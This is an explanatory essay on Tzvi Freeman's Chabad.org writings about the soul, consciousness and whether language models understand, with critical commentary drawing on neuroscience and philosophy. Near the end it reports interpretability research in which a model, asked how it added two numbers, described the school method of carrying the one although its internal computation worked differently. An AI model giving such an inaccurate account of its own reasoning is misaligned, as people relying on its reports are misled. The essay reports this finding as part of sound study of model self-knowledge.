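# Tzvi Freeman's Chabad.org Essays on Artificial Intelligence and the Soul

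## Tzvi Freeman, Chabad.org and the readers of the essays

Tzvi Freeman is a rabbi, author and former software designer from Vancouver who works as a senior editor at Chabad.org, the website of the Chabad-Lubavitch movement. Chabad is a branch of Hasidism, the Jewish religious revival that began in eastern Europe in the eighteenth century and brought mystical teaching into ordinary religious life. In a few popular essays, Freeman draws on that teaching to ask what a soul is, whether a large language model (LLM) understands anything, and what people should build with AI. LLMs are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers first train them to predict the next piece of text. Freeman's main authority is Rabbi Menachem Mendel Schneerson (1902–1994), Chabad's seventh leader, whom followers call the Rebbe.

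The essays are religious teaching for a general audience. Freeman quotes Genesis and the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, within a few paragraphs of a complaint about Spotify. He seldom argues with professional philosophers. Much of what he asserts without argument makes more sense if one knows the Chabad movement and its readers.

### From the guitar to software to Chabad.org

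As a young man in Vancouver, Freeman took up radical politics, yoga and Taoism. He worked as a composer and classical guitarist until 1975, when he gave up that career to study Talmud and Jewish mysticism for nine years. He then divided his time between Hasidic storytelling and software. He designed educational programs, including the children's title *A to Zap!*, taught at DigiPen, a school for video-game developers, and worked as a consultant on educational technology. He calls himself a "multimedia software designer", so "designer" is a safer word for him than "programmer". This experience is relevant to essays about how tools affect the people who use them, though it is not training in machine learning.

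According to his Chabad.org author page, Tzvi Freeman served for five years as *mashpia*, or spiritual mentor, at a rabbinic seminary in Los Angeles and now lives in Sandy Springs, Georgia. AI is a small part of his output. His books include *Bringing Heaven Down to Earth*, a set of 365 short meditations on the Rebbe's teachings, and *Wisdom to Heal the Earth*. He also writes the site's Daily Dose of Wisdom and made fifty episodes of the *ChabadTalk Podcast* between 2018 and 2024.

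### Why Chabad took up technology early

Rabbi Shneur Zalman of Liadi founded Chabad in the eighteenth century and set out its thought in his book, the *Tanya*. The movement is now known for its outreach to Jews of every level of observance. Thousands of emissaries do this work around the world, mostly face to face. In *Chabad's Lesson for the AI Age*, Daphne Lazar Price describes rabbis on street corners inviting Jewish men to put on tefillin (small leather boxes holding scripture, worn in prayer) and families adding chairs to the Friday night table. She thinks a livestream matters only if it eventually brings someone to such a table.

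The Rebbe nonetheless had a religious argument for using every new medium. Mordechai Lightstone (2023), in *Chabad*, traces it to an old rabbinic teaching that the world did not deserve gold, and that God created it for the Tabernacle and the Temple. By the same reasoning, the Rebbe held that the purpose of technology was to spread Torah and kindness. Derher's *Taste the Future* (2014), from a Chabad magazine, reads the Zohar, the central work of Jewish mysticism, as predicting modern inventions, and says these help prepare the world for Moshiach, the Messiah. Freeman works within this tradition. In a recent piece excerpted on *Tzvi Freeman*, his author listing on the local Chabad site AlephNE.org, he writes that God created every future invention together with matter and energy.

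A believer can apply that doctrine to any invention after the fact, so it gives little help in deciding which ones to adopt. But Chabadpedia, an encyclopedia of the movement, records that the Rebbe rejected technologies that Chabad could not turn to holy use, such as a television in the home. He accepted radio, and edited the text of each lesson in Rabbi Yosef Weinberg's weekly programme on the *Tanya* before it was broadcast. Telephone relays followed in the 1970s and satellite broadcasts in 1980.

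Other Hasidic groups have judged AI differently. Pardes' *Hasidic approaches to AI* (2025) reports that when the Skver community banned AI in 2023, a Chabad Hasid named Moishy Goldstein responded within days with Kosher.Chat, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology and adapted to the concerns behind the ban. Freeman's willingness to find a good use for LLMs is thus characteristic of Chabad but does not represent the Hasidic position in general.

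Chabad.org began with a prayer book that Rabbi Yosef Yitzchak Kazen typed out for a woman in rural Texas. Lightstone writes that she asked him for it in 1989 because she was allergic to the ink in most books. Kazen posted it on FidoNet, a network of computer bulletin boards that predated the web. He later took programming classes and, with help from an internet group called the Dorsai Embassy, launched a site named "Chabad-Lubavitch in Cyberspace" in 1993. The biography *Yosef Yitzchak Kazen* dates the registration of the Chabad.org domain to February 1994. CrownHeights.info's *Before Amazon was Born, There was Chabad.org* places the site among the first 500 on the web. The History of the Web's *ask a rabbi*, written from outside the movement, more cautiously places it among the first thousand, and adds that Kazen cared more about spreading knowledge of Judaism than about recruiting people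 to Chabad. He answered readers' questions until his death in 1998.

### The essays

Chabad.org gathers its writing on AI in a collection called *Judaism and Artificial Intelligence*. It credits the collection to a "team of scholars" and lists titles without authors. Freeman certainly wrote two essays on AI, and very probably a third, on consciousness.

- By July 2023: *Why I'm Not Excited That Science Hasn't (Yet) Found Consciousness in Your Brain*, on how the soul relates to the brain (probable).
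- October 2024: *Is AI the New Tower of Babel*, on technology and purpose, with an account of what LLMs do.
- By May 2026: *Human Language Intelligence and Torah*, on speech and the soul, subtitled *The Rebbe's Classic Treatment of the "Five Voices at Sinai"*.

There is a small doubt about whether Freeman wrote the first item. Its title appears without an author's name in Chabad.org's list of science pieces, *Essays*, and in a 2023 blog post, *roman v greek civilisn*, that reproduces the full text. But the essayist claims to be a student of the Rebbe and includes a personal translation of one of the Rebbe's letters, and Freeman is an established translator of the Rebbe. The essay also describes the soul of a rock as the force that keeps the rock in existence, as does the "Five Voices" essay.

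That last essay appears under Freeman's name on local Chabad sites, for instance in JewishFolsom.org's listing *Tzvi Freeman*, but most of its ideas predate his writing. Freeman explains that he started from a talk the Rebbe gave in 1957, as Rabbi Yoel Kahan had retold it, then blended in source material, rearranged sections and added explanations. He does not mark which sentences are his. The theory of language comes from the Rebbe and earlier Chabad teachers, but the decision to apply the talk to machines is plainly Freeman's, since he opens by asking whether a machine can be alive and whether there can be intelligence without a soul.

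The collection also contains pieces on Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post abuse, on image generators, and on whether to thank a home robot called NEO. These pieces have no byline, so they can't be taken as evidence of what Freeman thinks. In a newer signed piece, he mentions in passing that he gave a collage to ChatGPT for analysis, so he evidently uses the tools he writes about.

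### Who reads them

Neither Chabad.org nor any outside body appears to have published readership figures for the AI essays, and figures for the whole site don't show whether this handful of essays has many readers or almost none. Lightstone put the site's audience in 2023 at nearly 60 million visitors a year, with material in eight languages and an "Ask the Rabbi" service that answered more than 75,000 people annually. *Study Finds Chabad Most Cited Jewish Source in AI* (2026), an article on the Chabad news site Anash.org, cites an outside estimate of similar size, 7.844 million visits in April 2026, from the analytics firm Similarweb. One person can make several visits, and that April included Passover, when people look up how to run a Seder, so twelve times the monthly figure would probably overstate the year. The same article reports that the site has more than 102,000 pages. *Chabad.org*,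 an older profile on the movement's headquarters site, gives 9,000 pages and a million users a year.

The weekly email gives a better idea of how readers come across an essay. Chabad.org Magazine sent out the Babel essay on 31 October 2024 under the subject line *Is AI the New Tower of Babel?* (2024), with Freeman's byline. The same email included thirteen facts about Abraham's father Terah, a quiz on the monthly minor holiday, a video on the link between tefillin and computers, and an interview with a former evangelical minister who became a Hasidic Jew. The timing followed the synagogue calendar, as that week's Torah reading, the portion of Noah, contains the story of Babel. Many subscribers will therefore have come across the essay mainly as commentary on the weekly reading, and only secondarily as a contribution to a debate about AI. At least one subscriber forwarded the whole email to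 a public blog with the words "Spread some Torah".

Local Chabad websites also carry the essays. About 1,500 of these sites run on a shared platform called ChabadOne, and the British site Lchaim.org.uk has its own copy of the author listing, *Tzvi Freeman*, which includes the "Five Voices" essay. This widens the possible audience, but a copy on a shared platform is not evidence that anyone in the local community chose or read the essay.

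Some readers work in technology. Tech Tribe, a Chabad affiliate for young Jews in tech and digital media, used Freeman's translation of a 1951 address by the Rebbe in a newsletter on AI, *The Rebbe's Mission Statement and The AI Era*. Other readers distrust technology. Beneath a short Chabad.org meditation on technology as a "springboard to wonder", one reader predicted that technology would destroy God's creation and looked forward to a simpler life close to nature. The consciousness essay mentions emails and texts from people who were pleased that neuroscience had not yet explained consciousness and who expected scientists to have to admit the soul in the end. The essay first sets out to correct the poor argument of these religious allies.

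Freeman's prose suggests much the same readership. He opens the Babel essay with the whole biblical story in translation, for people who may not remember it, and he explains that the *Bet Hamikdash* is the temple in Jerusalem that Moshiach will build. He also explains how an LLM predicts words. Yet he uses *tikkun* (repair) and "halachist" (an authority on Jewish law) without explaining them. He seems to imagine a Jewish reader who knows American popular culture and some Hebrew words but has no technical background. The "Five Voices" essay is harder to follow. Freeman defines *kol* (voice) and a difficult Yiddish word for self-transcendence, but he also expects readers to follow two tables that match letters of God's name to worlds and levels of soul. He makes this easier with comparisons to photons and spaceships.

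In both essays, Freeman assumes that God exists and gave the Torah. Readers who reject those premises can still assess what he writes about LLMs or efficiency, but he offers them no separate argument for the theology.

### Divine speech, the soul and the divine image

In the first chapter of Genesis God creates by speaking, and the Mishnah, the oldest layer of the Talmud, counts ten utterances by which the world came into being. Hasidic teachers hold that God still speaks each thing into existence at every moment, and that without this speech it would be as though the thing had never existed. Shneur Zalman develops the idea in "The Portal of Unity and Faith", part of the *Tanya*. The idea gives letters unusual importance. In Chabad thought *otiot*, the Hebrew word for letters, means both the elements from which God forms the world and the signs and sounds that people use. Freeman relies on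 both meanings when he writes about human language.

"Soul" also has a wider meaning here than in everyday English. Freeman uses it for the underlying reality that shows itself as a thing's existence or life, not for a separate part added to a body. In this sense, a stone has a kind of soul, and plants, animals and people have progressively richer ones. Chabad also teaches that a person has two main souls, which the writer Alexander Poltorak describes as one godly and one natural; Freeman often calls the second the animal soul. The divine image is a separate idea, drawn from the statement in Genesis that God made humans in God's own image. Jewish writers disagree about its meaning. The medieval philosopher Maimonides identified the image with the intellect, while Lazar Price connects it with the unique contribution that every person, Jewish or not, can make to the world. When Chabad writers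 ask what sets humans apart, they particularly emphasize speech. They cite the ancient Aramaic translation of Genesis by Onkelos, in which Adam becomes "a speaking spirit", and the traditional Hebrew name for the human being, *medaber*, the speaker. A machine that converses is therefore harder to reconcile with this definition than one that only calculates better than people do.

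## What Freeman means by a soul, and how it relates to the brain

*Why I'm Not Excited That Science Hasn't (Yet) Found Consciousness*, a 2023 piece that Freeman very probably wrote, gives the fullest account of the soul in these essays. It is about the human brain and never mentions computers, but anyone asking whether a machine could have a soul in the author's sense has to start from its explanation of what a soul is.

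### The bet and the ghost

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years science would discover how neurons produce consciousness. Brain scanning was improving quickly, and Koch expected the answer to be a "piece of cake", according to ZME Science's *Philosopher outsmarts brain scientist in decades long consciousness bet*. The bet was forgotten until a science journalist, Per Snaprud, found a recording. Koch conceded at a conference in New York in June 2023 and gave Chalmers a case of wine.

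The readers who wrote to Freeman counted this as a win for the soul. Freeman did not, and he hopes Koch will eventually be proved right. He objects that these readers reduce the soul to "an invisible cog in the system", a picture the philosopher Gilbert Ryle mocked as "the ghost in the machine". It belongs to dualism, the view that mind and body are two distinct kinds of thing, and Freeman calls it quite foreign to traditional Jewish ideas.

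Freeman is right that if the soul is used to explain what neuroscience can't, it has less to explain as neuroscience advances. But his historical claim is too strong. *In Search of the Soul* retells a rabbinic story in which body and soul blame each other for a person's sins. The body says it has lain in the grave like a stone since the soul left, and the soul says it has been flying about like a bird. Rabbi Yehudah HaNasi replies that God resurrects the dead so that the whole person can face judgment. His answer treats body and soul as a unity, but the story assumes that they can separate. Popular Jewish writing also still uses the idea of the soul as a ghost. An article on the outreach site Hidabroot describes images projected onto a screen in the brain and argues that someone must be watching the screen. Freeman is defending one of several Jewish views of the soul.

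### The letter to Dr. Elkana

Freeman's alternative comes from the Rebbe. In 1956 Dr. D. Elkana wrote to the Rebbe, in Hebrew, that happiness was nothing more than hormones travelling from certain glands to the brain. The Rebbe, who had studied at the University of Berlin, replied that one should expect something of the kind. In Freeman's translation, body and soul are "truly integrated and united as a single whole", so whatever occurs in the soul causes some corresponding event in the body. The Rebbe added that everything that exists is spiritual and, beyond that, divine, rather than reducible to matter.

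Freeman applies this to consciousness, arguing that neuroscientists will naturally find brain activity to match each conscious state because nothing can happen in the soul without a counterpart in the body. He also asserts the converse, that nothing happens in the body unless it is happening in the soul, which goes further than the sentences he quotes from the letter. Koch took the usual approach of looking for how consciousness emerges from neural activity, but Freeman reads the Rebbe as saying that neural activity emerges from something happening in the soul.

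That last step does not follow from the unity of body and soul. If the two are one, neither has to be more basic. The physicist Carlo Rovelli accepts the unity and draws the opposite conclusion. Noema's *There Is A Soul, But Not A Transcendent One* (2026) summarizes his view that soul and body are the same substance, and that we separate them out of a habit left over from the religious history of Western philosophy. Everyday medicine does not support Freeman's view either. An anesthetic acts on neurons and the patient loses consciousness, as one would predict if the brain produces consciousness. Freeman can reply that the drug's action is also an event in the soul, but this only redescribes the result.

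Freeman admits that his reversal makes it hard to explain how an immaterial soul produces anything material. He writes that the Rebbe often raised this question and pointed to a morning blessing that praises God for working wonders. Rabbi Moshe Isserles, a sixteenth-century legal authority, identified the wonder as the connection of a spiritual entity to a physical one. This seems closer to Descartes than to the "single whole" of the Elkana letter, because it describes two entities that need a wonder to connect them.

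### Chalmers is closer than the essay suggests

Freeman says this view is the opposite of what Koch and Chalmers believe, because he takes their wager to assume that consciousness emerges from the brain. That fairly describes what Koch was betting on, but it is wrong about Chalmers.

Chalmers named the "hard problem of consciousness", the question of why the brain's processing comes with any inner experience. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he suggested that experience might be a fundamental feature of the world, like mass and charge, with its own laws linking it to physical processes. He cited electromagnetism as a precedent. When nineteenth-century physicists could not explain it in mechanical terms, they added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to their list of basic things. Freeman later offers nearly the same parallel as a reason to prefer the Rebbe's view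 to Chalmers's.

Rabbi Steven Gotlib sets out the underlying argument in *Toward a Jewish Theology of Consciousness*, an essay for the Jewish ideas website 18Forty. We can coherently imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody experiences anything. If such a world is logically possible, the physical facts do not guarantee consciousness, so consciousness is a further fact about our world. Chalmers calls the resulting position naturalistic dualism.

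Koch once found this absurd. Scientific American's *Christof Koch on Free Will, the Singularity and the Quest* recounts that at a 1994 conference in Tucson, Koch asked Chalmers why he didn't just say that "the Holy Ghost comes down and makes you conscious". But Koch's view changed too, and Gotlib quotes him summarizing a theory he now favors, on which consciousness is "an intrinsic fundamental property of reality". So neither party to the bet holds the simple view that the essay presents as the opposing one.

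Freeman and Chalmers still disagree. Chalmers keeps the physical world as physics describes it and adds experience, while Freeman thinks the physical world is itself an expression of something spiritual. Chalmers's imaginary world without experience also seems impossible on Freeman's premises, because a body would do nothing if nothing were happening in its soul. The extra laws Chalmers proposes are laws of nature that don't depend on God.

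### Gravity, electricity and the printed page

The essay's main positive argument is a comparison with physics. Newton found that one formula for the gravitational force between two masses covers both a falling apple and an orbiting planet. Freeman writes that people took gravity to be a universal force that shows itself in apples and planets, and that nobody proposed it emerged from them. Maxwell's equations did the same for electricity, magnetism and light. Freeman concludes that when one pattern turns up in many places, scientists assume a deeper reality that generates it. In his view, consciousness is the deeper reality behind certain activity in the brain, and the soul is the deeper reality behind everything that makes up an organism's life.

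Freeman's history is weaker than he suggests. Newton's friend Nicolas Fatio de Duillier tried to derive gravity from the interaction of physical things, telling the Royal Society in 1690 that it came from tiny particles striking bodies from all sides. More importantly, scientists have often found that something they thought was basic could be explained by the interaction of smaller parts. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained heat by a fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, but physicists now explain it by the motion of molecules. Biologists likewise gave up vital force once chemistry could account for what living things do. A pattern that recurs in many places may come from something basic or from many small parts acting together, and only further investigation can show which.

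Scientists also accepted gravity because they could calculate with it. An astronomer can use Newton's formula to predict where a planet will be next year, and a physicist can derive the speed of light from Maxwell's equations. Freeman offers no measurable quantity of soul and no law connecting it to neurons, so his comparison illustrates what he means but is not evidence that he is right.

Freeman anticipates a reader who denies that forces are real and treats gravity as a manner of speaking. He reports that the Rebbe complained in a 1969 talk that many scientists take this view to avoid acknowledging the transcendent. Freeman asks whether such a reader would call consciousness unreal too. He expects the answer to be no, and then asks why consciousness should not count as a deeper reality alongside matter and energy. But some philosophers do answer yes, or nearly. Gotlib cites Daniel Dennett,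 who described consciousness as a "user-illusion". Others answer no and still reject Freeman's conclusion, such as John Searle, who held that consciousness is real and irreducible and that it emerges from the brain. A storm is real without being a fundamental element of the universe, and Freeman never explains why consciousness must be different.

Towards the end, Freeman moves closer to his opponents. He agrees that "our experience of consciousness" emerges from physical activity and can occur only once there is neural activity. In his view, the brain takes a fundamental element of the universe and confines it to one body and one point of view. He writes that brain activity is consciousness only "as much as the printed words inside a book are a story". He describes the soul's consciousness as clothed in electrical signals, the way a story is clothed in words.

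Freeman's concession that experience emerges from neurons weakens his position more than he seems to notice. Chalmers's hard problem is about experience, so Freeman has to explain the same thing Koch does. It is also unclear what the more basic consciousness is like before a brain gives it a point of view. He may mean that only embodied experience needs neurons, which would leave room for a soul that survives death, but he doesn't develop the point. His comparison with a book has another problem, because printed words become a story when someone reads them. If the soul reads the brain, Freeman is back to the ghost in the machine, and if there is no reader, the comparison leaves out what needed explaining.

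### Why a rock has a soul

Freeman's wide use of "soul" goes back to Rabbi Isaac Luria, the sixteenth-century mystic known as the Ari, who taught that even stones have souls. Some interpreters thought this was because stones could heal or serve as charms. Shneur Zalman said more simply that a rock has a soul because it exists. On this view, existing is an activity, and any activity needs a force to sustain it. That force is divine speech. The Steinsaltz Center's commentary stresses that soil and stones depend on it just as living creatures do. According to a *Tanya* lesson on Israel National News, the divine ray in a stone is so contracted that the stone cannot even grow, while the ray in plants is less contracted.

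Freeman explains this to modern readers in terms of physics. The rock depends on the forces that bind its atoms together, and the atoms depend on something that keeps them in existence. He sees "nothing wrong with calling that force the soul of the rock". *What Is a Soul*, another Chabad.org article, opens with the same comparison to gravity and electromagnetism, and its author claims that everyone really agrees on this point.

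Translating divine speech into the forces that bind atoms joins two different ideas. Those forces are measurable, and a hammer that overcomes them in a stone leaves gravel. On Shneur Zalman's account, without divine speech there would not even be gravel. Physicists have no force that keeps matter in existence and see no need for one, since in physics matter goes on existing without it. Whether existence needs sustaining from moment to moment is an old question in theology. A reader who accepts that it does can call the sustaining power a soul, but the strong nuclear force is not evidence for that power.

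Freeman calls consciousness a fundamental element of the universe, with gravity as his model, but he denies that this means a rock or a matzah ball in soup feels anything. "There's no such implication," he writes. Since gravity acts on rocks as well as on people, he has to explain why rocks would not be conscious too. His answer is that consciousness plays out through "a sufficiently integrated structure in the human brain", and he turns to neuroscience for an account of which structures are integrated enough. Other Jewish writers go further. The Montreal neurologist Hyman Schipper, who has built a theory of consciousness from Jewish mysticism and modern physics, tells Hoffman that consciousness "informs every aspect of existence". Gotlib links the *Tanya* to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout the physical world.

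### Two theories and their test

According to integrated information theory (IIT), a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole that cannot be broken down into independent pieces. Its supporters express this as a score, with higher scores meaning more consciousness. At zero, in Koch's summary, the system "does not feel like anything". According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Freeman misnames slightly, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to many other regions, which can then use it for speech, memory and decisions.

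*Guerra de conciencias* (2024) describes a 2018 meeting at the Allen Institute in Seattle where researchers with rival theories planned an "adversarial collaboration", in which rivals agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. The team, the Cogitate Consortium, presented first results in 2023 and published the full study in *Nature* in 2025. The study's 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for half a second to a second and a half. Researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors around the head or, in epilepsy patients, with implanted electrodes.

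Each theory passed some tests and failed others. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image did, as IIT's supporters had predicted, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony between areas there that the theory also requires. They could tell from the prefrontal cortex what category of thing a person was seeing, which fit GNWT, but they found little trace there of some other details of the image. The second burst of activity that GNWT's supporters expected when the image vanished was mostly missing.

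Writing after the first results, Freeman found that both theories had "fared surprisingly well" and called the outcome "stunning progress". His summary is broadly fair, since he reports that both theories made predictions that failed, but his praise is generous. Scientific American reports that in September 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a public letter calling IIT pseudoscience, and others objected strongly to the letter. The experiment tested where and when activity occurs in human brains, and it could not show whether that activity produces consciousness or expresses a soul.

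The two theories differ sharply on what would make a computer conscious. Under IIT, consciousness depends on the physical cause and effect inside the hardware, and an ordinary digital chip scores very low whatever program it runs. Koch put this conclusion in the subtitle of a 2019 book, which Mind Matters (2025) gives as *Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*. The same program on hardware wired more like a brain might score higher. Under GNWT, consciousness depends on how information moves, so a computer that broadcast information in the right way could be conscious whatever its hardware. Researchers disagree about whether language models do anything equivalent.

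Freeman blurs the difference between meaning and physical interaction when he says that the idea of integration in integrated information theory (IIT) also describes words, sentences and well-crafted essays. A paragraph may lose its meaning when someone cuts it up, but its ink marks do not act on one another, and IIT's score measures physical interaction. Under IIT, then, a chatbot's coherent prose is not evidence that the machine producing it is conscious.

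### A rock, a brain and a language model

The essay's principles give different answers for different things, and for the computer all of them are inferences.

| | A soul that keeps it in existence | A soul that shows itself as life | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes (stated) | No, since it does not live or grow (inferred) | Not implied (stated) |
| Living human brain | Yes (inferred from the rule for all things) | Yes, as part of an organism (stated) | Yes, clothed in electrical activity (stated) |
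| Computer running a language model | Yes (inferred) | No, since it is not an organism (inferred) | Left open (inferred) |

On Shneur Zalman's reasoning, a server in a data center has a soul because it exists. Running a program is an activity, so by the same rule it must also have some force behind it, but this is equally true of running a washing machine. An AI therefore has a soul in the sense that a rock does, but we can't infer from this whether it has a mind.

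The essay offers support for both sides of the question of whether AI could be conscious. The phrase "sufficiently integrated structure" suggests IIT, under which language models on today's ordinary chips are probably not conscious. The comparison with a story suggests the opposite, because a story stays the same when it passes from paper to a recording or a screen. If consciousness relates to the brain as a story relates to print, silicon might carry it too. Freeman writes only about human brains here and does not choose between these views. He leaves the question of whether a chatbot understands what it writes for a separate discussion.

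### What could count against it

Near the end, Freeman asks what would falsify this idea of the soul and says the question is "a little beyond my pay grade". He offers a partial answer, by which he seems to mean that evidence for the ghost in the machine would count against him. If researchers found thoughts that went on with no matching activity anywhere in the body, that would contradict his claim that nothing occurs in the soul without a bodily counterpart. Such a finding would be very hard to establish, because a scanner that detects nothing may have missed something. It would also count equally against materialism, so it cannot help anyone choose between the two views.

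The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Gotlib quotes in a piece for 18Forty, similarly complains that panpsychism "explains nothing" and leads to no testable predictions. The physicist Sean Carroll adds that it puts a layer of metaphysics on top of a physical description that already works. Gotlib's best reply comes from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, who grants that panpsychists and materialists expect the same observations, with one exception. If consciousness is fundamental, we should expect to be conscious, while nothing in a purely physical description would lead us to expect it. Freeman could use this reply to support his claim that consciousness is basic, but it would not support his claim that a rock has a soul, because by his account that soul need not be conscious.

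In the passage of the Elkana letter that closes the essay, the Rebbe derives the unity of body and soul from the oneness of God, not from evidence about the brain. He takes God's oneness to mean that nothing exists apart from God.

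## Why Freeman says chatbots model thought without understanding it

In *Is AI the New Tower of Babel*, Freeman starts with how LLMs work, because he thinks people who don't understand a tool are easily "seduced by its flash". His explanation of chatbots barely draws on his theology of the soul.

Freeman writes that an LLM models the aggregate of all the human words available in digital form, and that the original goal was only to predict the next word. In training, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the writer actually used slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

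Freeman sums this up as collecting patterns, or "looking at what usually happens next". Most long sentences have never appeared before, so a model can't predict well just by counting what followed them in the past. It has to find regularities that carry over to new sentences, and Freeman sees that these go well beyond grammar. The words that follow "I can't believe she's gone" depend on whether the previous paragraph was about a funeral or a flight to Miami. Context, mood and emotion all affect which words come next, so a model that predicts well ends up modeling these too, and it starts to sound human.

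Freeman writes that, as far as he knows, no one had theorized that intelligence and emotion could be modeled in this way. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney had done so for intelligence in 1999, when he proposed that compressing text, which depends on predicting the next symbol, could serve as a test for artificial intelligence. Freeman also describes only the first stage of training. Developers then train models on people's ratings of their answers and on problems with checkable solutions, so a finished chatbot reflects more than what people usually write next.

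### The currency graph

Freeman bases his argument on a comparison between an LLM and a currency graph. The graph can show how a currency fluctuates, but nobody would say it understands what currency is. Likewise, he argues, an LLM represents meaning, context and emotion without understanding or feeling any of them.

Freeman words the claim carefully. He tells readers that he is struggling to avoid describing LLMs in human terms, and he writes of the idea that they understand, "I don't see any reason to believe that to be so." This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they do, but it doesn't prove that they can't. Freeman doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

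Chatbots also draw conclusions themselves, whereas someone who knows about money has to draw them from a currency graph. Companies now connect LLMs to software tools and sell them as agents that carry out long tasks. If a graph could explain a devaluation, recommend selling and then place the order, we would be much less sure that it understood nothing.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced the internal steps one of its models used to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas, a word that was not in the sentence, and used it to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model combined two facts to work out a third, which is understanding in at least a modest, practical sense.

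Freeman could give up the graph and compare an LLM to a simulation instead, though he has not made this reply. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, even though it runs by itself and responds to changing conditions. But a computer that simulates addition really does add. So the reply depends largely on whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. If understanding consists of using information correctly to reach conclusions, a good enough model of it is real understanding. If understanding also requires someone to whom the words mean something, the model may not qualify. Freeman seems to assume this requirement, since he denies feeling and understanding to chatbots in the same sentence, but he doesn't argue for it.

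Asking the model does not settle the matter. Lindsey and colleagues also had their model add 36 and 59. Internally, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method in school textbooks. Freeman would expect this of a system that learned from human writing how people explain addition. Later that year, Lindsey artificially activated concepts inside several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best of them detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. A model's reports about itself are therefore sometimes connected to what is happening inside it, but neither experiment could detect feeling. Freeman's "no reason to believe" holds up better for feeling than for understanding.

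### Why the Rebbe ranked language above intelligence

Freeman comes back to LLMs in *Human Language Intelligence and Torah*, his reworking of the Rebbe's 1957 talk. He asks early on what separates a machine talking from a human speaking.

The talk is about the five voices the rabbis counted in the verses of Exodus where God gives the Torah at Sinai. A voice, in this sense, makes something hidden accessible. Everything has one, even a stone. Freeman sorts the voices into four levels that also exist inside each person.

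| In the world | Its voice | In the human soul | What it can get beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, water and other inert matter | Silence | Letters | Nothing, since any change comes from outside |
| Plants | Growth | Emotions | Their present form, but not their place |
| Animals | Life and will | Intellect | Their place, but not their own nature |
| Humans | Shared language | The capacity for language | The boundary between self and other |

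Only the Torah has the fifth voice. Through it God gives God's own self rather than information, which is why the rabbis compared Sinai to a wedding. Jeremiah also counts five voices at a wedding. The fifth voice corresponds to *yechidah*, a level of the soul that never became separate from God. Freeman concludes that people should study Torah aloud, so that it passes from speech into the mind, then the heart, and then action.

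Freeman makes the surprising claim that intellect is on the level of animals, though he grants that human intellect can override instinct and look for something higher than itself. In his view, it overrides instinct because of how it understands the situation, and it reaches for something higher because it has judged that thing to be better. The self is still doing the reaching, which Freeman compares to trying to lift yourself by your own hair. He thinks that in conversation, a speaker pays even more attention to what the listener is hearing than to the words. He traces this ability to a place in the soul where self and other are not yet distinct.

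This is persuasive as a description of good conversation but weaker as a ranking. People often speak because they have judged that they should, or because they want something, so the claim has to be about the capacity for language, not each use of it. Intellect also has some of the same openness, since Freeman says a person can genuinely understand a position entirely contrary to their own nature.

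The ranking is Schneerson's, but Freeman argues for it differently. In *Parshas Yisro*, an English translation of the edited talk, Schneerson first gives intellect as the advantage humans have over animals, whose character he defines by emotion. He moves intellect down to the animal level of the soul only in the next section. Freeman says from the start that animals have minds too, and that language gives humans the ability to break free of instinct. His approach suits readers who have watched computers overtake people at one intellectual task after another.

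Freeman also claims that without *otiot*, the letters of the soul, "we cannot know what we know". Some people who lose almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess, which counts against the claim if *otiot* are words. Freeman could answer that *otiot* are broader than words, since he notes that the term sometimes covers the articulations of music. But then the claim would no longer be about the kind of language an LLM processes.

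Freeman doesn't mention machines after his opening questions, so readers have to reconstruct his answers. An LLM works with letters, the lowest of the four levels. Freeman describes words as shared tools, "detached from you entirely", so a machine could presumably arrange them well without the capacity that produces human speech. Its intelligence would not make it human either, since intellect is "only the beast of the soul". It also would not be alive in the way a rabbit is, because a rabbit acts on its own decisions, while a chatbot acts on a user's request and a developer's training.

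The success of LLMs fits one part of this scheme rather well. Developers trained models on language and got something like reasoning, as one might expect if language is more basic than intellect. But another part becomes harder to defend, because if a voice reveals what is inside a thing, and the rabbit's struggle in your hands shows that it is alive, Freeman needs to explain why a machine's fluent conversation reveals nothing similar.

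### The speaking spirit and the talking bird

Eli Rubin, a contributing editor at Chabad.org according to 18Forty, offers a reason in "Adam, The Speaking Creature", an essay more systematic than Freeman's. 18Forty's *Steven Gotlib & Eli Rubin* lists the essay as background to a podcast conversation on AI and being human.

Rubin points out that Genesis calls both Adam and the animals *nefesh chayah*, which Onkelos translates as "speaking spirit" for Adam but only "living creature" for the animals. The medieval commentator Nachmanides inferred that, for Onkelos, the intellectual soul became a speaking soul when God breathed it into Adam. Rubin adds that intelligence can't be what sets humans apart, because angels have it too. Shneur Zalman taught that letters belong to the soul as an engraving belongs to stone, unlike ink, which remains a different substance from the parchment.

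At the end of the nineteenth century, Rabbi Shalom DovBer Schneersohn, Chabad's fifth leader, wrote that a talking bird is not a speaker because its words come only from the trained movements of its vocal organs, while human words come from the soul's own capacity for language. The distinction now reads like a comment on chatbots, though Rubin suspects that he had the newly invented telephone in mind. On this view, where words come from matters far more than how intelligent or intelligible they are.

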